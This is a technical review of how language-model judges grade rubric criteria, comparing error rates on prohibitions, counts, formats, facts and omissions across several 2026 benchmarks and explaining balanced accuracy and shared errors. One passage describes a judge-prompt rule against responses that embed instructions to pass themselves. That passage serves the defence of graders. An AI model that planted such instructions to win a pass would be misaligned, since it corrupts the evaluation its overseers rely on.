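# How language-model judges grade absence, prohibitions, counts, formats and facts

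## What a judge must establish to grade one criterion

Rubric-based evaluation is a method of grading open-ended text, such as a letter, a research summary or an answer to a medical question, that has no single correct version. The grader works from a rubric, a list of criteria that each state one requirement, and decides whether the text meets each one. The method comes from education. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how educational researchers distinguish holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgment, from analytic rubrics, which score each criterion separately. AI developers have adopted the analytic kind. Because human graders are slow and expensive, developers commonly use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, as the grader, or judge.

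Criteria differ greatly in what a grader must do to decide them. A grader can confirm that a letter gives a date by finding the date, but no passage in the letter can confirm that it leaves nothing out. Many people suspect that judges misgrade some kinds of criterion more often than others. To test this, we first need to establish what a correct verdict on each kind requires.

### From verdicts to a score

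For each criterion, the judge receives the user's instruction, the response under evaluation and the text of the criterion, and returns a verdict of met or unmet. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the verdict as a function of these three texts that equals 1 when the response satisfies the criterion and 0 otherwise. In practice, judge prompts also include grading rules. The prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026) requires a short reason followed by PASS or FAIL and forbids the judge from adding quality requirements that the criterion does not state. It also tells the judge to treat any instructions inside the response as content to evaluate, so that a response cannot pass merely by including an instruction to pass it.

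A weighted sum turns the verdicts into a score. For K criteria with verdicts v₁ to v_K and weights w₁ to w_K that add up to 1, *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) defines the score as

s = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_Kv_K

so a response that meets every criterion scores 1. Some rubrics also contain penalty criteria, which describe faults and carry negative weights. The formula in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) allows for them by dividing the weighted sum by the total of the positive weights alone, which keeps the maximum at 1.

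Benchmark designers use such scores to compare models, as in HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions. Developers can also use rubric scores as the numerical reward in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its responses score higher. According to Pan and colleagues, the attraction is that a partly correct response earns partial credit. But an error in a single verdict carries into the summed score, and then into any comparison or training that uses it.

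### One reply and six criteria

Suppose a customer asks an online shop how to return a kettle, and a model drafts the answer. The draft has two headings. The first is followed by three bulleted steps: request a return code, pack the kettle with the code on the box, and hand the parcel to the courier within 14 days. The second is followed by one sentence promising the refund by 14 March, less a $4 return fee. The shop's refund policy has a fourth step, keeping the courier's receipt until the money arrives, and the actual fee is $5.

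The rubric has six criteria:

1. Says the refund arrives by 14 March.
2. Does not mention a competitor.
3. Has exactly three bullet points.
4. Leaves out no step of the refund policy.
5. Is laid out under two headings.
6. States the correct fee.

The draft meets criteria 1, 2, 3 and 5 and fails 4 and 6. If the date, the policy steps and the fee are worth three points each and the other criteria one point each, the draft earns six of twelve points, or 50%. A judge that overlooks the missing receipt raises the score to 75%. A judge that also accepts the $4 fee gives full marks to a reply that misinforms the customer about the fee.

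### Witnesses and searches

A witness is a passage in the reply that settles a verdict by itself. For criterion 1, the witness is the sentence with the date. Once the judge finds it, the rest of the reply cannot change the verdict unless the reply contradicts itself. If the date were missing, no single passage would show that, and the judge would have to read the whole reply to establish that the criterion is unmet.

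The burden of proof is reversed for "does not mention a competitor". A single sentence about a competitor shows that the criterion is unmet, but a judge must check the whole response to establish that it is met. In logical terms, "mentions X" is an existential claim that at least one passage mentions X, and its denial is a universal claim about every passage. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the instruction asks for two sentences without the letter "e" and the response is "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The first sentence contains no "e", so a judge that stopped there would pass the response, but the word "near" in the second is enough to fail it.

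A complete search takes more work as responses grow. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on research reports that average about 7,100 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and on records of coding sessions that average about 49,400. Under their guidelines, human graders must draw evidence from the entire response and may not give a pass merely because no violation is immediately visible. "Search" here refers to the checking that would justify a verdict, not to how a judge works internally. A language model receives the whole response as input, but that does not guarantee that every passage affects its verdict.

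A count combines both tasks. "Exactly three bullet points" means at least three and at most three. Finding three distinct bullets establishes the first half, but only a search that finds no fourth establishes the second. The judge can miss a bullet or count one twice, and if it does both, the mistakes can cancel and produce a correct verdict from a faulty count. The judge also needs to know what counts as a bullet point. Whoever wrote the criterion has to decide whether an indented sub-point is one.

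Format criteria depend more on layout than on meaning. To grade "laid out under two headings", a judge must count the headings and check that the text sits under them. Here too, the criterion must define its standard. Aich and colleagues cite "exactly 20 pages", which no grader can check until someone specifies how to format the pages.

Criterion 4 is the first that the judge cannot grade from the reply alone, because it needs a list of the steps to decide whether the reply leaves one out. If the prompt includes the refund policy, the judge can take the list from there. Otherwise it has to reconstruct the list from general knowledge of how refunds work. It must then look for each step in the reply, and if any step is missing, the criterion is unmet. If the list itself lacks a step, rereading the reply will not supply it.

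Criterion 6 looks much like criterion 1, but it also depends on something outside the reply. The judge can mark "Says the refund arrives by 14 March" as met without knowing when the money will really arrive. To grade "States the correct fee", the judge must find the fee in the reply and compare it with the true one. Lee and colleagues divide such checks into faithfulness, where the supplied material is enough to decide (such as a fee schedule in the prompt), and factuality, where the judge must rely on its own knowledge. A rubric writer can remove the difficulty by putting the answer into the criterion. For "states that the fee is $5", the judge only has to check for a mention. If the writer supplies neither the answer nor a source, the result is what Aich and colleagues call ungrounded verification. Their example is a criterion that awards ten points if the totals of thirty invoices "are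 correct" but gives the grader no totals to compare.

| Criterion | Kind | What justifies "met" | What justifies "unmet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the refund arrives by 14 March | Named requirement | One witness | A complete search without a witness |
| Does not mention a competitor | Prohibition | A complete search without a witness | One witness |
| Has exactly three bullet points | Count | Three distinct bullets and a search that finds no fourth | Four distinct bullets, or a search that finds fewer than three |
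| Leaves out no step of the refund policy | Open omission | A full list of steps and a witness for each | One step on the list without a witness |
| Is laid out under two headings | Format | Two headings, no third, and the text beneath them | A different number of headings, or text outside them |
| States the correct fee | Factual | A stated fee that matches an outside source | A mismatch, or no stated fee |

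A reply that gives no fee fails the criterion "States the correct fee" but passes "Any fee it states is correct", because it contains no wrong fee. *VERDI* (2026), a study of judges that check text against a source document, handles this with a separate criterion on whether the text makes any factual claims. If it makes none, it trivially satisfies the accuracy criteria.

We can also predict from the table that a judge that searches incompletely will err in different directions on different kinds of criteria. It wrongly fails criterion 1 if it overlooks the sentence with the date, and wrongly passes criterion 2 if it overlooks a competitor's name. The same weakness in reading can therefore make a judge look harsh on requirements and lenient on prohibitions. On an open omission, the judge can err in either direction, with a wrong pass if its list lacks a step and a wrong fail if it overlooks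 a witness.

Benchmarks that test judges do not all divide criteria along these lines. Pan and colleagues sort theirs into 13 types, including content inclusion, content exclusion, quantity limits, format structure and ordering. Lee and colleagues use eight types based on the kind of check a criterion needs, so required words and forbidden words both fall under the lexical type. Peng and colleagues use four broader categories for research reports. Their "Numbers" category covers counts, dates and time windows, and "Facts" covers both factual claims and whether the report includes the right content. None of the three has a separate type for "leaves nothing out", so a result for inclusion or facts does not show how well a judge grades open omissions.

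### Three meanings of "absence"

Discussions of judges use the word "absence" for three different situations. In two of them, prohibitions and unmet requirements, the criterion names something the judge can recognise, and the judge searches the response for it. Finding nothing supports a pass if the criterion prohibits the thing and a fail if the criterion requires it.

An open search for gaps is a different task. The criterion does not name what is missing, so the judge must first work out what the response should contain. A rubric writer can turn this task into ordinary requirements by listing each item. For example, "leaves out no step of the refund policy" becomes four criteria, one of them "tells the customer to keep the courier's receipt". The gap in the response is the same, but the judge now knows what to look for. Evidence that judges overlook unnamed gaps therefore does not show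 that they overlook missing items that a criterion names, and it shows even less about prohibitions.

The wording of a prompt can lead a judge to treat a prohibition as a requirement. Under the prompt that Peng and colleagues reused for research reports, the judge decides whether the response "adequately covers" the criterion and answers "no" if the response fails to mention the criterion's content. This works for a criterion such as "says the refund arrives by 14 March". But a judge that applied the prompt literally to "does not mention a competitor" would fail a reply for not mentioning competitors, which is what the criterion requires. To grade such a criterion correctly, the judge has to depart from the prompt's literal wording.

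### Hard cases

Witnesses are sometimes hard to recognise. Suppose the shop's reply contains the sentence "Please do not take the kettle to a Brightway store, which cannot process our returns", and Brightway is a competitor. Although the sentence names Brightway only to warn the customer off, it is still a mention, so criterion 2 is unmet. A judge that passes the reply because the warning doesn't favour Brightway has graded a different criterion, "does not promote a competitor". The shop may well have meant that one, in which case the rubric should be rewritten. Peng and colleagues record a real error of this kind, in which a criterion required Chinese output but the judge passed English output because it matched the language of the user's request.

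Now suppose the reply refers to "the big electrical shop across the road". It doesn't name the shop, but any local customer would know which one it is. The guidelines of Peng and colleagues accept clear paraphrase as equivalent unless the criterion demands a particular term. By that rule the reply fails "does not mention a competitor" and passes "does not contain the word Brightway". In another example from the same paper, condensed from a real case, an assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. When asked for a key, it refused and explained that the workspace had a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion asked whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge marked the criterion as satisfied because the assistant had kept the key secret, but the human label was unsatisfied because the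 explanation revealed the rule.

Fainter allusions have no right answer. Two careful people could disagree about whether "You may have seen lower prices elsewhere" mentions a competitor. Peng and colleagues told their annotators to flag such items instead of guessing, and removed about 6% of the collected criteria because they were ambiguous or unverifiable. This makes the labels trustworthy, but it also means judges are tested on clearer criteria than many rubrics contain.

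If a criterion bans a word, using that word inside a quotation still breaks the ban. A reply that repeats the customer's question, "Is Brightway cheaper?", contains the word "Brightway", just as an "e" inside quotation marks would break the ban on that letter. The reply also violates "does not mention a competitor" as written, because it includes the competitor's name, even though the customer said it first. A rubric writer who cares only about the shop's own statements has to say so in the criterion.

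### False passes, false fails and balanced accuracy

Researchers decide whether a judge's verdict is wrong by comparing it with a reference verdict, called the gold label, which people usually supply. Peng and colleagues had two groups label every item independently. The groups agreed on 90.4% of the criteria, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. Pan and colleagues instead derived their labels from agreement among several language models, then compared a sample of 160 with human verdicts and found 85.0% agreement. Some of a judge's apparent errors will therefore be errors in the labels.

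A judge can make two kinds of error. A false pass is marking an unmet criterion as met, such as accepting the $4 fee in the kettle example. A false fail is marking a met criterion as unmet, for instance because the judge overlooked the date. Many papers call these false positives and false negatives, but those names can be confusing when the "positive" finding is a violation, as it often is in safety testing.

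Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold labels, can be high even when a judge detects no failures. If 85 of 100 criteria are met, a judge that always answers "met" has an accuracy of 85% but catches none of the 15 failures. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on met criteria with the accuracy on unmet ones. For this judge it is the average of 100% and 0%, or 50%, the same as for a coin toss. A judge that catches 10 of the 15 failures and wrongly fails 10 of the 85 met criteria also has an accuracy of 85%, but its balanced accuracy is the average of 88.2% and 66.7%, about 77.5%.

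The proportions in this example are realistic. Of the 653 gold labels that Lee and colleagues collected, 555 (85%) are "yes". A judge that always answered "yes" would have agreed with more of these labels than eight of the eleven judge configurations they tested did. Its balanced accuracy would be 33%, because they also use a third label, "partial". Sometimes most criteria are unmet. In the benchmark of Peng and colleagues, responses meet 83% of the criteria for coding sessions but only 39% of those for research reports. A judge that always answers "met" would look accurate on the first set and inaccurate on the second, though its balanced accuracy is 50% on both.

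*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason to prefer the measure. Evaluators mostly want to know which of two models does better, and an imperfect judge shrinks the difference between them. For example, a judge might pass 95% of the criteria that are met and 40% of those that are not. If a model meets 85% of its criteria, the judge passes 0.95 × 85 + 0.40 × 15, or 86.75%. If a model meets 75%, the judge passes 81.25%. The real gap of 10 points shrinks to 5.5. The shrinking factor, 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, is known as Youden's J and always equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. At a balanced accuracy of 50%, the factor is zero, and the models look the same however much they differ.

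Balanced accuracy does not show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. The judge just described grades 95% of met criteria and 60% of unmet ones correctly, for a balanced accuracy of 77.5%. A judge with those two figures swapped has the same balanced accuracy, but it wrongly fails 40% of met criteria instead of wrongly passing 40% of unmet ones. Checking whether judges are too lenient about prohibitions, for example, requires separate figures for false passes and false fails.

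### What makes an error systematic

Language models' output is usually partly random, so the same judge may return different verdicts on the same criterion and response. If a verdict is wrong on one call but right on most others, the error is random noise, and taking the majority verdict of several calls tends to remove it. Peng and colleagues show that if one call returns the gold label with probability p, the majority of three independent calls is correct with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Voting therefore raises accuracy from 90% to 97.2% when p = 0.9, but lowers it from 10% to 2.8% when p = 0.1. An error of the second kind is consistent, meaning that it usually recurs when the call is repeated.

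A judge's stability therefore does not show that it is correct. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight repeated runs, but a judge that always answers "met" would score 100% on that test. Lee and colleagues measured stability and correctness separately and found that the more correct judges were not always more stable.

A judge that repeats a mistake on one item does not necessarily misgrade that kind of criterion. It might make a hundred repeatable mistakes spread evenly over dates, bans, counts and headings, half of them false passes and half false fails. Such errors are systematic only in the weak sense that they recur when the judge grades the same items again. Errors are systematic in a stronger sense when the kind of criterion predicts them, for example when a judge errs more often on prohibitions than on named requirements of similar difficulty,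 or when its errors on open omissions are mostly false passes. Different judges may or may not share such a tendency. When Peng and colleagues compared the mistakes of three leading models, the sets overlapped by only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding sessions, which suggests that many mistakes depend on the particular judge rather than the criterion.

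## Error rates by type of criterion

If prohibitions, counts, formats or facts are harder to grade than other criteria, judges should make more errors on them. Three benchmarks from 2026 allow at least part of this comparison. Pan and colleagues tested judges on answers to chat instructions, Peng and colleagues on research reports and coding sessions, and Lee and colleagues on answers to instructions with several constraints. Their results do not show that judges consistently grade prohibitions or counts worse than other criteria. But the benchmarks leave out some of the criteria on which a weakness would appear, so they are weaker evidence against one than they first seem.

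### Chat responses

Pan and colleagues took their instructions and criteria from six existing benchmarks, whose criteria people had written or checked. Nine open models, most of them small, wrote the responses, so the failures come from real model output. GPT-5.1 then sorted the criteria into 13 types. The table shows how often four judges agreed with the gold labels on eight of these types and on the whole benchmark of 3,486 items.

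| Type of criterion | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content exclusion | 80.4% | 87.8% | 71.4% | 83.9% |
| Content inclusion | 77.1% | 86.8% | 72.3% | 80.6% |
| Quantity limit | 78.6% | 86.6% | 68.7% | 88.6% |
| Format structure | 75.9% | 86.1% | 66.8% | 84.9% |
| Ordering | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |
| Quality requirements | 74.8% | 83.2% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
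| Task completion | 73.5% | 86.6% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Role persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| All criteria | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |

Content exclusion criteria include prohibitions, such as a ban on the letter "e". All four judges scored higher on these criteria than on the benchmark as a whole, by 0.2 points (GPT-4o) to 2.9 points (Qwen3). Three of the four also scored higher on exclusion than on inclusion. On quantity limits, three judges scored higher than they did overall, o3-mini by 7.2 points, while GPT-4o scored 2.5 points lower.

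The four judges were least accurate on task completion (74.7% on average), role persona (75.6%) and quality requirements (76.4%), against 79.1% on all criteria. Pan and colleagues suggest that task completion and quality requirements are hard because they lack clear standards, and that the boundaries of a persona are often vague. That is plausible for a criterion such as whether a reply fits a painfully shy 11-year-old girl. But their example of task completion is whether the model changed each instance of one phrase to another. That standard is clear, and the judge has to search the whole response for a leftover phrase, as it would for a prohibition. The type with "exclusion" in its name therefore doesn't include every criterion that needs a complete search.

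GPT-4o, the oldest of the four judges, is clearly weak on form. It scored 67.0% on the three form types together (quantity, format and ordering). Its worst result on any type was 61.3% on ordering, such as checking that a list runs from oldest to newest. In contrast, gpt-oss and o3-mini both did better on ordering than on any other type.

Pan and colleagues also describe format structure as consistently difficult for all four judges, but their figures support only the narrower claim that each judge did worse on it than on the form types taken together, which is the comparison they use to mark weak results. Only Qwen3 and GPT-4o scored clearly below their overall scores on format structure, by 1.6 and 4.4 points. The gap for gpt-oss was a negligible 0.1 points. o3-mini scored 84.9% on format structure, which is below its 87.3% average on form but 3.5 points above its overall score.

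Format structure is also a broader type than its name suggests. Pan and colleagues give the example of checking whether a text is formatted as a travelogue video script, which is partly a question of genre. Lee and colleagues would put a required kind of text, such as an itinerary or a report, under "Content" and keep "Format" for layouts such as tables, headings and bullet lists. A middling score on format structure therefore does not show how well a judge recognises a table.

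Small differences between types may also be due to chance. If the 3,486 items were spread evenly over the 13 types, each type would have about 268 items, and an accuracy near 80% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 5 points. The items are actually spread unevenly, so the margin is wider for the rarer types. GPT-4o's result on ordering and o3-mini's on quantity limits stand out even with a 5-point margin, but most of the differences in the table do not.

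A more serious problem for prohibitions is that the figures measure only overall accuracy. If most prohibitions in the set are met, a judge could match Qwen3's 80.4% on content exclusion and still miss most of the violations. The results of Pan and colleagues rule out a large drop in overall accuracy on prohibitions, but judges could still tend to pass responses that break them.

### Research reports and coding sessions

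Peng and colleagues used human labels for all 2,458 items and reported balanced accuracy for each category, which avoids relying on model labels or plain accuracy. They tested 18 judges. The table leaves out Llama 3.1 8B, which scored close to chance on research reports. Each row gives the lowest, median and highest balanced accuracy among the other 17.

| Material | Category | What it covers | Lowest | Median | Highest |
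|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Format | Structure, presentation, placement | 91.7% | 93.9% | 95.6% |
| Research reports | Numbers | Counts, dates, time windows | 85.0% | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| Research reports | Facts | Claims, evidence, coverage of content | 82.3% | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| Research reports | Logic | Reasoning, causes, implicit conditions | 82.1% | 87.4% | 95.7% |
| Coding sessions | Task | Requested behaviour and code changes | 71.5% | 81.5% | 87.1% |
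| Coding sessions | Planning | Progress over several steps | 74.0% | 81.4% | 92.6% |
| Coding sessions | Tools | Use of tools and their outputs | 59.2% | 78.3% | 90.3% |
| Coding sessions | Rules | Safety, system and project rules, style of communication | 66.8% | 76.4% | 89.0% |

In research reports, format was the easiest category for 15 of the 17 judges. Sixteen did better on format than on both logic and facts, and the exception, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did only 0.1 points better on logic than on format. This is evidence against a general weakness on formats. Numbers were not a general weakness either, since 12 of the 17 judges did better on them than on both logic and facts.

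Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the clearest exception. It scored 95.2% on format, the second-best of any judge, but 85.0% on numbers, where every other judge in the table, including much smaller ones, did better. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also had their lowest scores on numbers, though by less than a point. Because the numbers category mixes counts with dates and time windows, these scores do not show whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 miscounts or overlooks dates outside the permitted range.

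The best judges err about as often as a careful person who labels each item once. Peng and colleagues compared the original labels of their two groups of annotators with the final gold labels, and the groups averaged a balanced accuracy of 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding sessions. The best judge on reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7% overall, and the best on coding sessions, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%.

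On coding sessions, the median judge scored about 3 to 5 points lower on tools and rules than on tasks and planning, which gives more support to the view that some types are harder. Of these categories, rules are the closest to prohibitions, because a system rule often forbids something. But the gap comes from the weaker judges. The four best judges overall on coding sessions, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, all did better on rules than on tasks.

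Individual scores on tool criteria are also sensitive to single judgments. About 92 coding criteria concern tools, and only 17% of all coding criteria are unmet. If the same share holds for tools, about 16 of those criteria are unmet, and a judge that misses one more of them loses about 3 points of balanced accuracy. A difference of a few points between two judges could therefore come from one or two criteria, although the full spread, from 59.2% to 90.3%, is too large to explain this way.

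### Partial compliance and added requirements

Lee and colleagues use a "partial" label, which shows how judges handle responses that meet a constraint only in part. A small open model answered their 141 instructions, and human annotators labelled 65 of the 653 constraints "no" and 33 "partial". Always answering "yes" would therefore give an accuracy of 0.850 (555/653). The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 0.858, about five more correct labels than that baseline, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning reached 0.775, about 49 fewer.

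Because of this imbalance, Lee and colleagues also compute an F1 score for each label. For "no", for example, F1 combines the share of gold "no" labels that the judge finds with the share of its own "no" verdicts that are right:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + wrongly given + missed)

A judge that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.92 (1,110/1,208) on "yes" and zero on "no" and "partial", for an average of 0.31. The real judges averaged between 0.44 and 0.64, so they detected some failures. They were good at recognising "yes", worse at "no" and by far the worst at "partial". Most graded partly met constraints as "yes" more often than as "partial".

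If a rubric allows only "met" and "unmet", a partly met criterion must be marked as one or the other. Peng and colleagues required annotators to mark a criterion as unmet if the response left out any mandatory part of it. By that rule, a judge that gives full credit for partial compliance produces a false pass. In Lee and colleagues' data, partly met constraints make up a third of all the constraints that responses did not fully meet.

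Lee and colleagues report stability, not accuracy, by type of constraint. When they reworded the judge's prompt or the response in ways that should not affect the labels, several commercial judges changed their verdicts most often on faithfulness, and some also did so on factuality. Verdicts on surface checks were generally steadier, but a stable judge can still be wrong, so this does not show that judges grade forbidden words or counts accurately. The benchmark could hardly show it for forbidden words, because it has only 25 constraints on words, required and forbidden combined, and at the overall rate of violations only two or three of those would be clear failures.

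Peng and colleagues found the same leniency towards partial compliance when they read through the mistakes of leading judges. They call it partial satisfaction, where the judge takes evidence for part of a criterion as evidence for all of it. One criterion required a table row to give a study's title, an F-test and a point about industry diversification. The row instead gave the market, the period and the main conclusion, but Qwen3.5-27B passed it because the row looked informative.

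In two other cases, a judge accepted partial satisfaction of a criterion, apparently because its search for evidence was incomplete. One criterion required all the information in a report to fall between 2019 and 2023. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the period stated in the report and missed older evidence in the text. Another criterion required a coding assistant to merge similar tests into parameterised ones (single tests that run on several inputs). GPT-5.4 identified some tests that the assistant had merged but missed repetitive ones that remained. One counterexample was enough to fail either criterion, but both judges stopped at supporting evidence. The same error would produce false passes on prohibitions, although these two criteria concerned dates and programming practice.

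The other pattern, which Peng and colleagues call requirement expansion, leads to false fails because the judge adds a condition that the criterion does not contain. For example, one report described the filters GitHub uses to catch text that matches public code. Human annotators judged that this met the criterion, but Claude Opus 4.7 failed the report for not explicitly calling the filters a necessary safeguard.

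Each judge was strict on some tasks and permissive on others. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding sessions, where it often treated optional steps as compulsory, but more permissive on research reports, where it accepted near matches. Claude Opus 4.7 was permissive on coding sessions but strict about facts and formatting in reports. Peng and colleagues base these descriptions on reading individual errors and do not give a rate for either pattern, so their account does not show which is more common on a given type of criterion.

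### How the choice of items can hide errors

Researchers who build a benchmark choose which criteria to keep and where the correct verdicts come from. Either choice can remove the errors that judges share. Pan and colleagues' procedure is a good example because it relies on other judges at every stage.

The benchmark was built from 20,685 criteria. Four models first graded all the criteria for each response in a single pass, and a criterion was dropped if all four gave the same verdict. The models then graded each remaining criterion on its own. If they now agreed, their verdict became the gold label, which produced the 2,034 items of the easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the first four models' explanations. If those two agreed, their verdict became the gold label, which produced the 1,452 items of the hard set. If they disagreed, the criterion was dropped.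 The two sets together contain 17% of the original criteria.

The first step is a sensible way to save effort, but it also removes every criterion on which all four models made the same mistake in that pass. For example, a set might contain 1,000 prohibitions and 1,000 named requirements. On the prohibitions, the four models all wrongly pass 100 violations, split on another 100 and grade the rest correctly. On the requirements, they split on 100 and grade the rest correctly. The benchmark keeps only the 100 split criteria of each kind. A fifth judge that also passes the 100 removed violations might score 75% on both kinds in the benchmark. On the full set, it would misgrade 125 prohibitions but only 25 requirements.

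On a set of 506 items with human labels, Pan and colleagues found that when the four models agreed, their verdict was right 96.6% of the time. That is reassuring about the average criterion, but it does not show whether the 3.4% that were wrong are spread evenly over the types of criterion. At that rate, 10,000 unanimous verdicts would include 340 shared mistakes, which could matter a great deal if most of them concerned one type.

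In the easy set, a mistake the models share becomes the gold label, so a judge is marked right for repeating it and wrong for avoiding it. In the hard set, the four models disagreed on every item, so at least one was wrong each time, and their original verdicts were at most 75% accurate on average. The hard set is therefore useful for separating good judges from bad ones, but its error rates are a poor guide to how often a judge errs on ordinary criteria. The best judge on the hard set was o3, with a balanced accuracy of 84.8%, and it was also one of the two models that had decided the set's labels.

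In the human check of 160 items, people rejected 24 of the labels. Most of the differences between types that Pan and colleagues report are a few points, so a somewhat higher rate of wrong labels on one type could create or erase them. Greater agreement among judges would not necessarily mean fewer wrong labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer rubric wording made judges agree more with one another but not with humans.

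Human labels remove this problem, but researchers still have to decide which criteria to include. Peng and colleagues excluded criteria that depended on missing outside information or combined several independent conditions. They would drop a demand for the "most up-to-date" information, for example, unless the task fixed a source or a date. These exclusions are necessary for reliable labels, but they also remove many criteria like "leaves nothing out" or "states the correct figure", for which the judge has to supply the standard. Good results in the fact and number categories therefore apply mainly to criteria that come with their own standard.

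Comparisons between types of criterion can also mislead because the types use different scales. In one test in *Autorubric* (2026), a framework for rubric-based grading, Gemini 3 Flash matched the gold label on 87% of items for factual accuracy, its best result on any criterion. On criteria with ordered levels, it matched the exact level only 38% to 58% of the time, though it was usually within one level. An exact match is harder when there are more levels. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion and one with unordered categories, so its results don't show whether a criterion was hard because of its subject or its scale.

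*IF-CRITIC* (2025), which develops a specialised judge of instruction following, first checks whether a constraint concerns length. If it does, the judge receives the measured length of the response and bases its verdict on that. This suggests that the developers did not trust a model to measure length by reading. The accuracy of such a judge on length constraints is therefore not evidence that language models can count.

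### Whether errors belong to the criterion or the judge

When judges misgrade a type of criterion, the cause may be the criterion itself or weaknesses particular to each judge. Different judges should fail on the same items if the criterion is the cause, and on different items if the cause is their own weaknesses. Two studies appear to reach opposite conclusions on this point.

The errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had low overlap (16.1% on research reports, 20.6% on coding sessions), so Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the model than on how hard the criterion is. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) found instead that very different judges were "wrong in the same places", as their subtitle puts it.

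Rao and Callison-Burch compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language-model judges on 5,003 items with human labels. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. To measure shared errors, they took each decision model's 12 most confident mistakes from each of seven sets of items, mostly graded on ordered levels, for a total of 84 mistakes per model. They then counted how often the three language-model judges gave the same wrong answer. The judges repeated Jev's mistakes in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) and the Decider's in 218 of 252 (86.5%).

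Shared tendencies alone would produce some of this agreement. If every judge tends to mark low, two judges will often give the same overly low mark, even if they don't have trouble with the same passage. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore used each judge's verdicts on other items with the same criterion and gold label to estimate how often it would be wrong anyway. The expected rates were 50.3% for Jev's mistakes and 47.9% for the Decider's. The actual rates are far higher, so the judges also share errors on particular items, not just a general tendency.

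The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they measure different things. The 16.1% overlap between the leading judges' errors in the study by Peng and colleagues is higher than independent errors would usually produce. If two judges each misgrade 100 of 1,000 criteria and their errors are unrelated, they will both misgrade about 10 of the 190 criteria that at least one of them gets wrong, an overlap of 5.3%. An overlap of 16.1%, calculated the same way, requires about 28 shared errors. On that calculation, the leading judges make mostly different errors but share nearly three times as many as chance would produce.

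The figure of 96.0% overstates the similarity. It covers only Jev's most confident mistakes, and Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges repeated confident mistakes more often than hesitant ones. It also comes mostly from graded scales, on which judges tended to rate responses lower than people did. HealthBench, whose criteria are either met or unmet, is closer to ordinary rubric grading. There, the language-model judges repeated 44.4% of the Decider's most confident mistakes, which is well above the 24.8% expected by chance but still less than half.

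Some shared errors may come from wrong gold labels, because every judge that grades a mislabelled item correctly appears to make the same mistake. The risk is greatest where people disagree. Of Jev's confident mistakes, 72 were on items with several human raters, and the raters had disagreed about 62 of these. Rao and Callison-Burch also found repeated errors on items where the raters were unanimous, so doubtful labels cannot explain all the shared errors. They suggest several other causes, including similar training data and grading conventions that the human raters knew but the criteria did not state, and note that their data cannot distinguish between these.

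Neither study sorts the shared errors into prohibitions, counts, formats and facts, so neither can show whether those types cause the errors, but the results by type offer some indirect evidence. Format was the easiest category in research reports for nearly every judge that Peng and colleagues tested, which suggests that the type itself matters. Pan and colleagues' results on ordering suggest otherwise, since GPT-4o did worst on the same type that two other judges did best on.

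Judges also differ in how readily they pass a response, whatever the type of criterion. When Pan and colleagues had three judges grade the same responses, one criterion at a time and with written reasoning, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%. A lenient judge will tend to miss more broken prohibitions than a strict one, but also more unmet requirements. If a judge misses many broken prohibitions, that is evidence of a special difficulty with prohibitions only if it misses unmet requirements less often.

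## Omissions: noticing what a response leaves out

The benchmarks that sort errors by type provide little information about open omissions, such as a skipped step of the refund policy. Researchers study these by deleting something from a complete text and testing whether a model notices. In 2025, models did badly at this even when they had the original text to compare against. In a 2026 study of judges that read doctors' notes, most did little better than chance when they looked for missing information in one pass, but they improved when they first listed what the note should contain.

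### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gives models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, asks them to list the missing lines, and scores their answers by F1. The 4,302 items use poems of 100 to 1,000 lines, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. The two versions of a document total about 5,000 tokens on average. A simple program could solve every item by comparing the two versions.

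The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged 71.2%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning at 69.6%. GPT-4o scored 42.0%. The tested models were available by mid-2025, and newer ones may do much better. Scores also varied widely between materials. Gemini scored 95.4% on number sequences but 30.9% on code changes, where no model scored above 40.0%.

Models tended to be worse at noticing missing lines when fewer were missing, at least in poems and number sequences. Fu and colleagues suggest that scattered single deletions are harder to follow than long missing stretches. If the same holds for judges, a response that leaves out one important point would be among the harder cases to grade.

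Fu and colleagues also tested whether models detect insertions more easily than deletions. They added lines about Harry Potter to poems and code changes, and asked three models to list the extra lines. The models averaged 95.6% on insertions and 38.8% on deletions from the same kinds of text. Fu and colleagues report this as a 56.9% drop, meaning percentage points.

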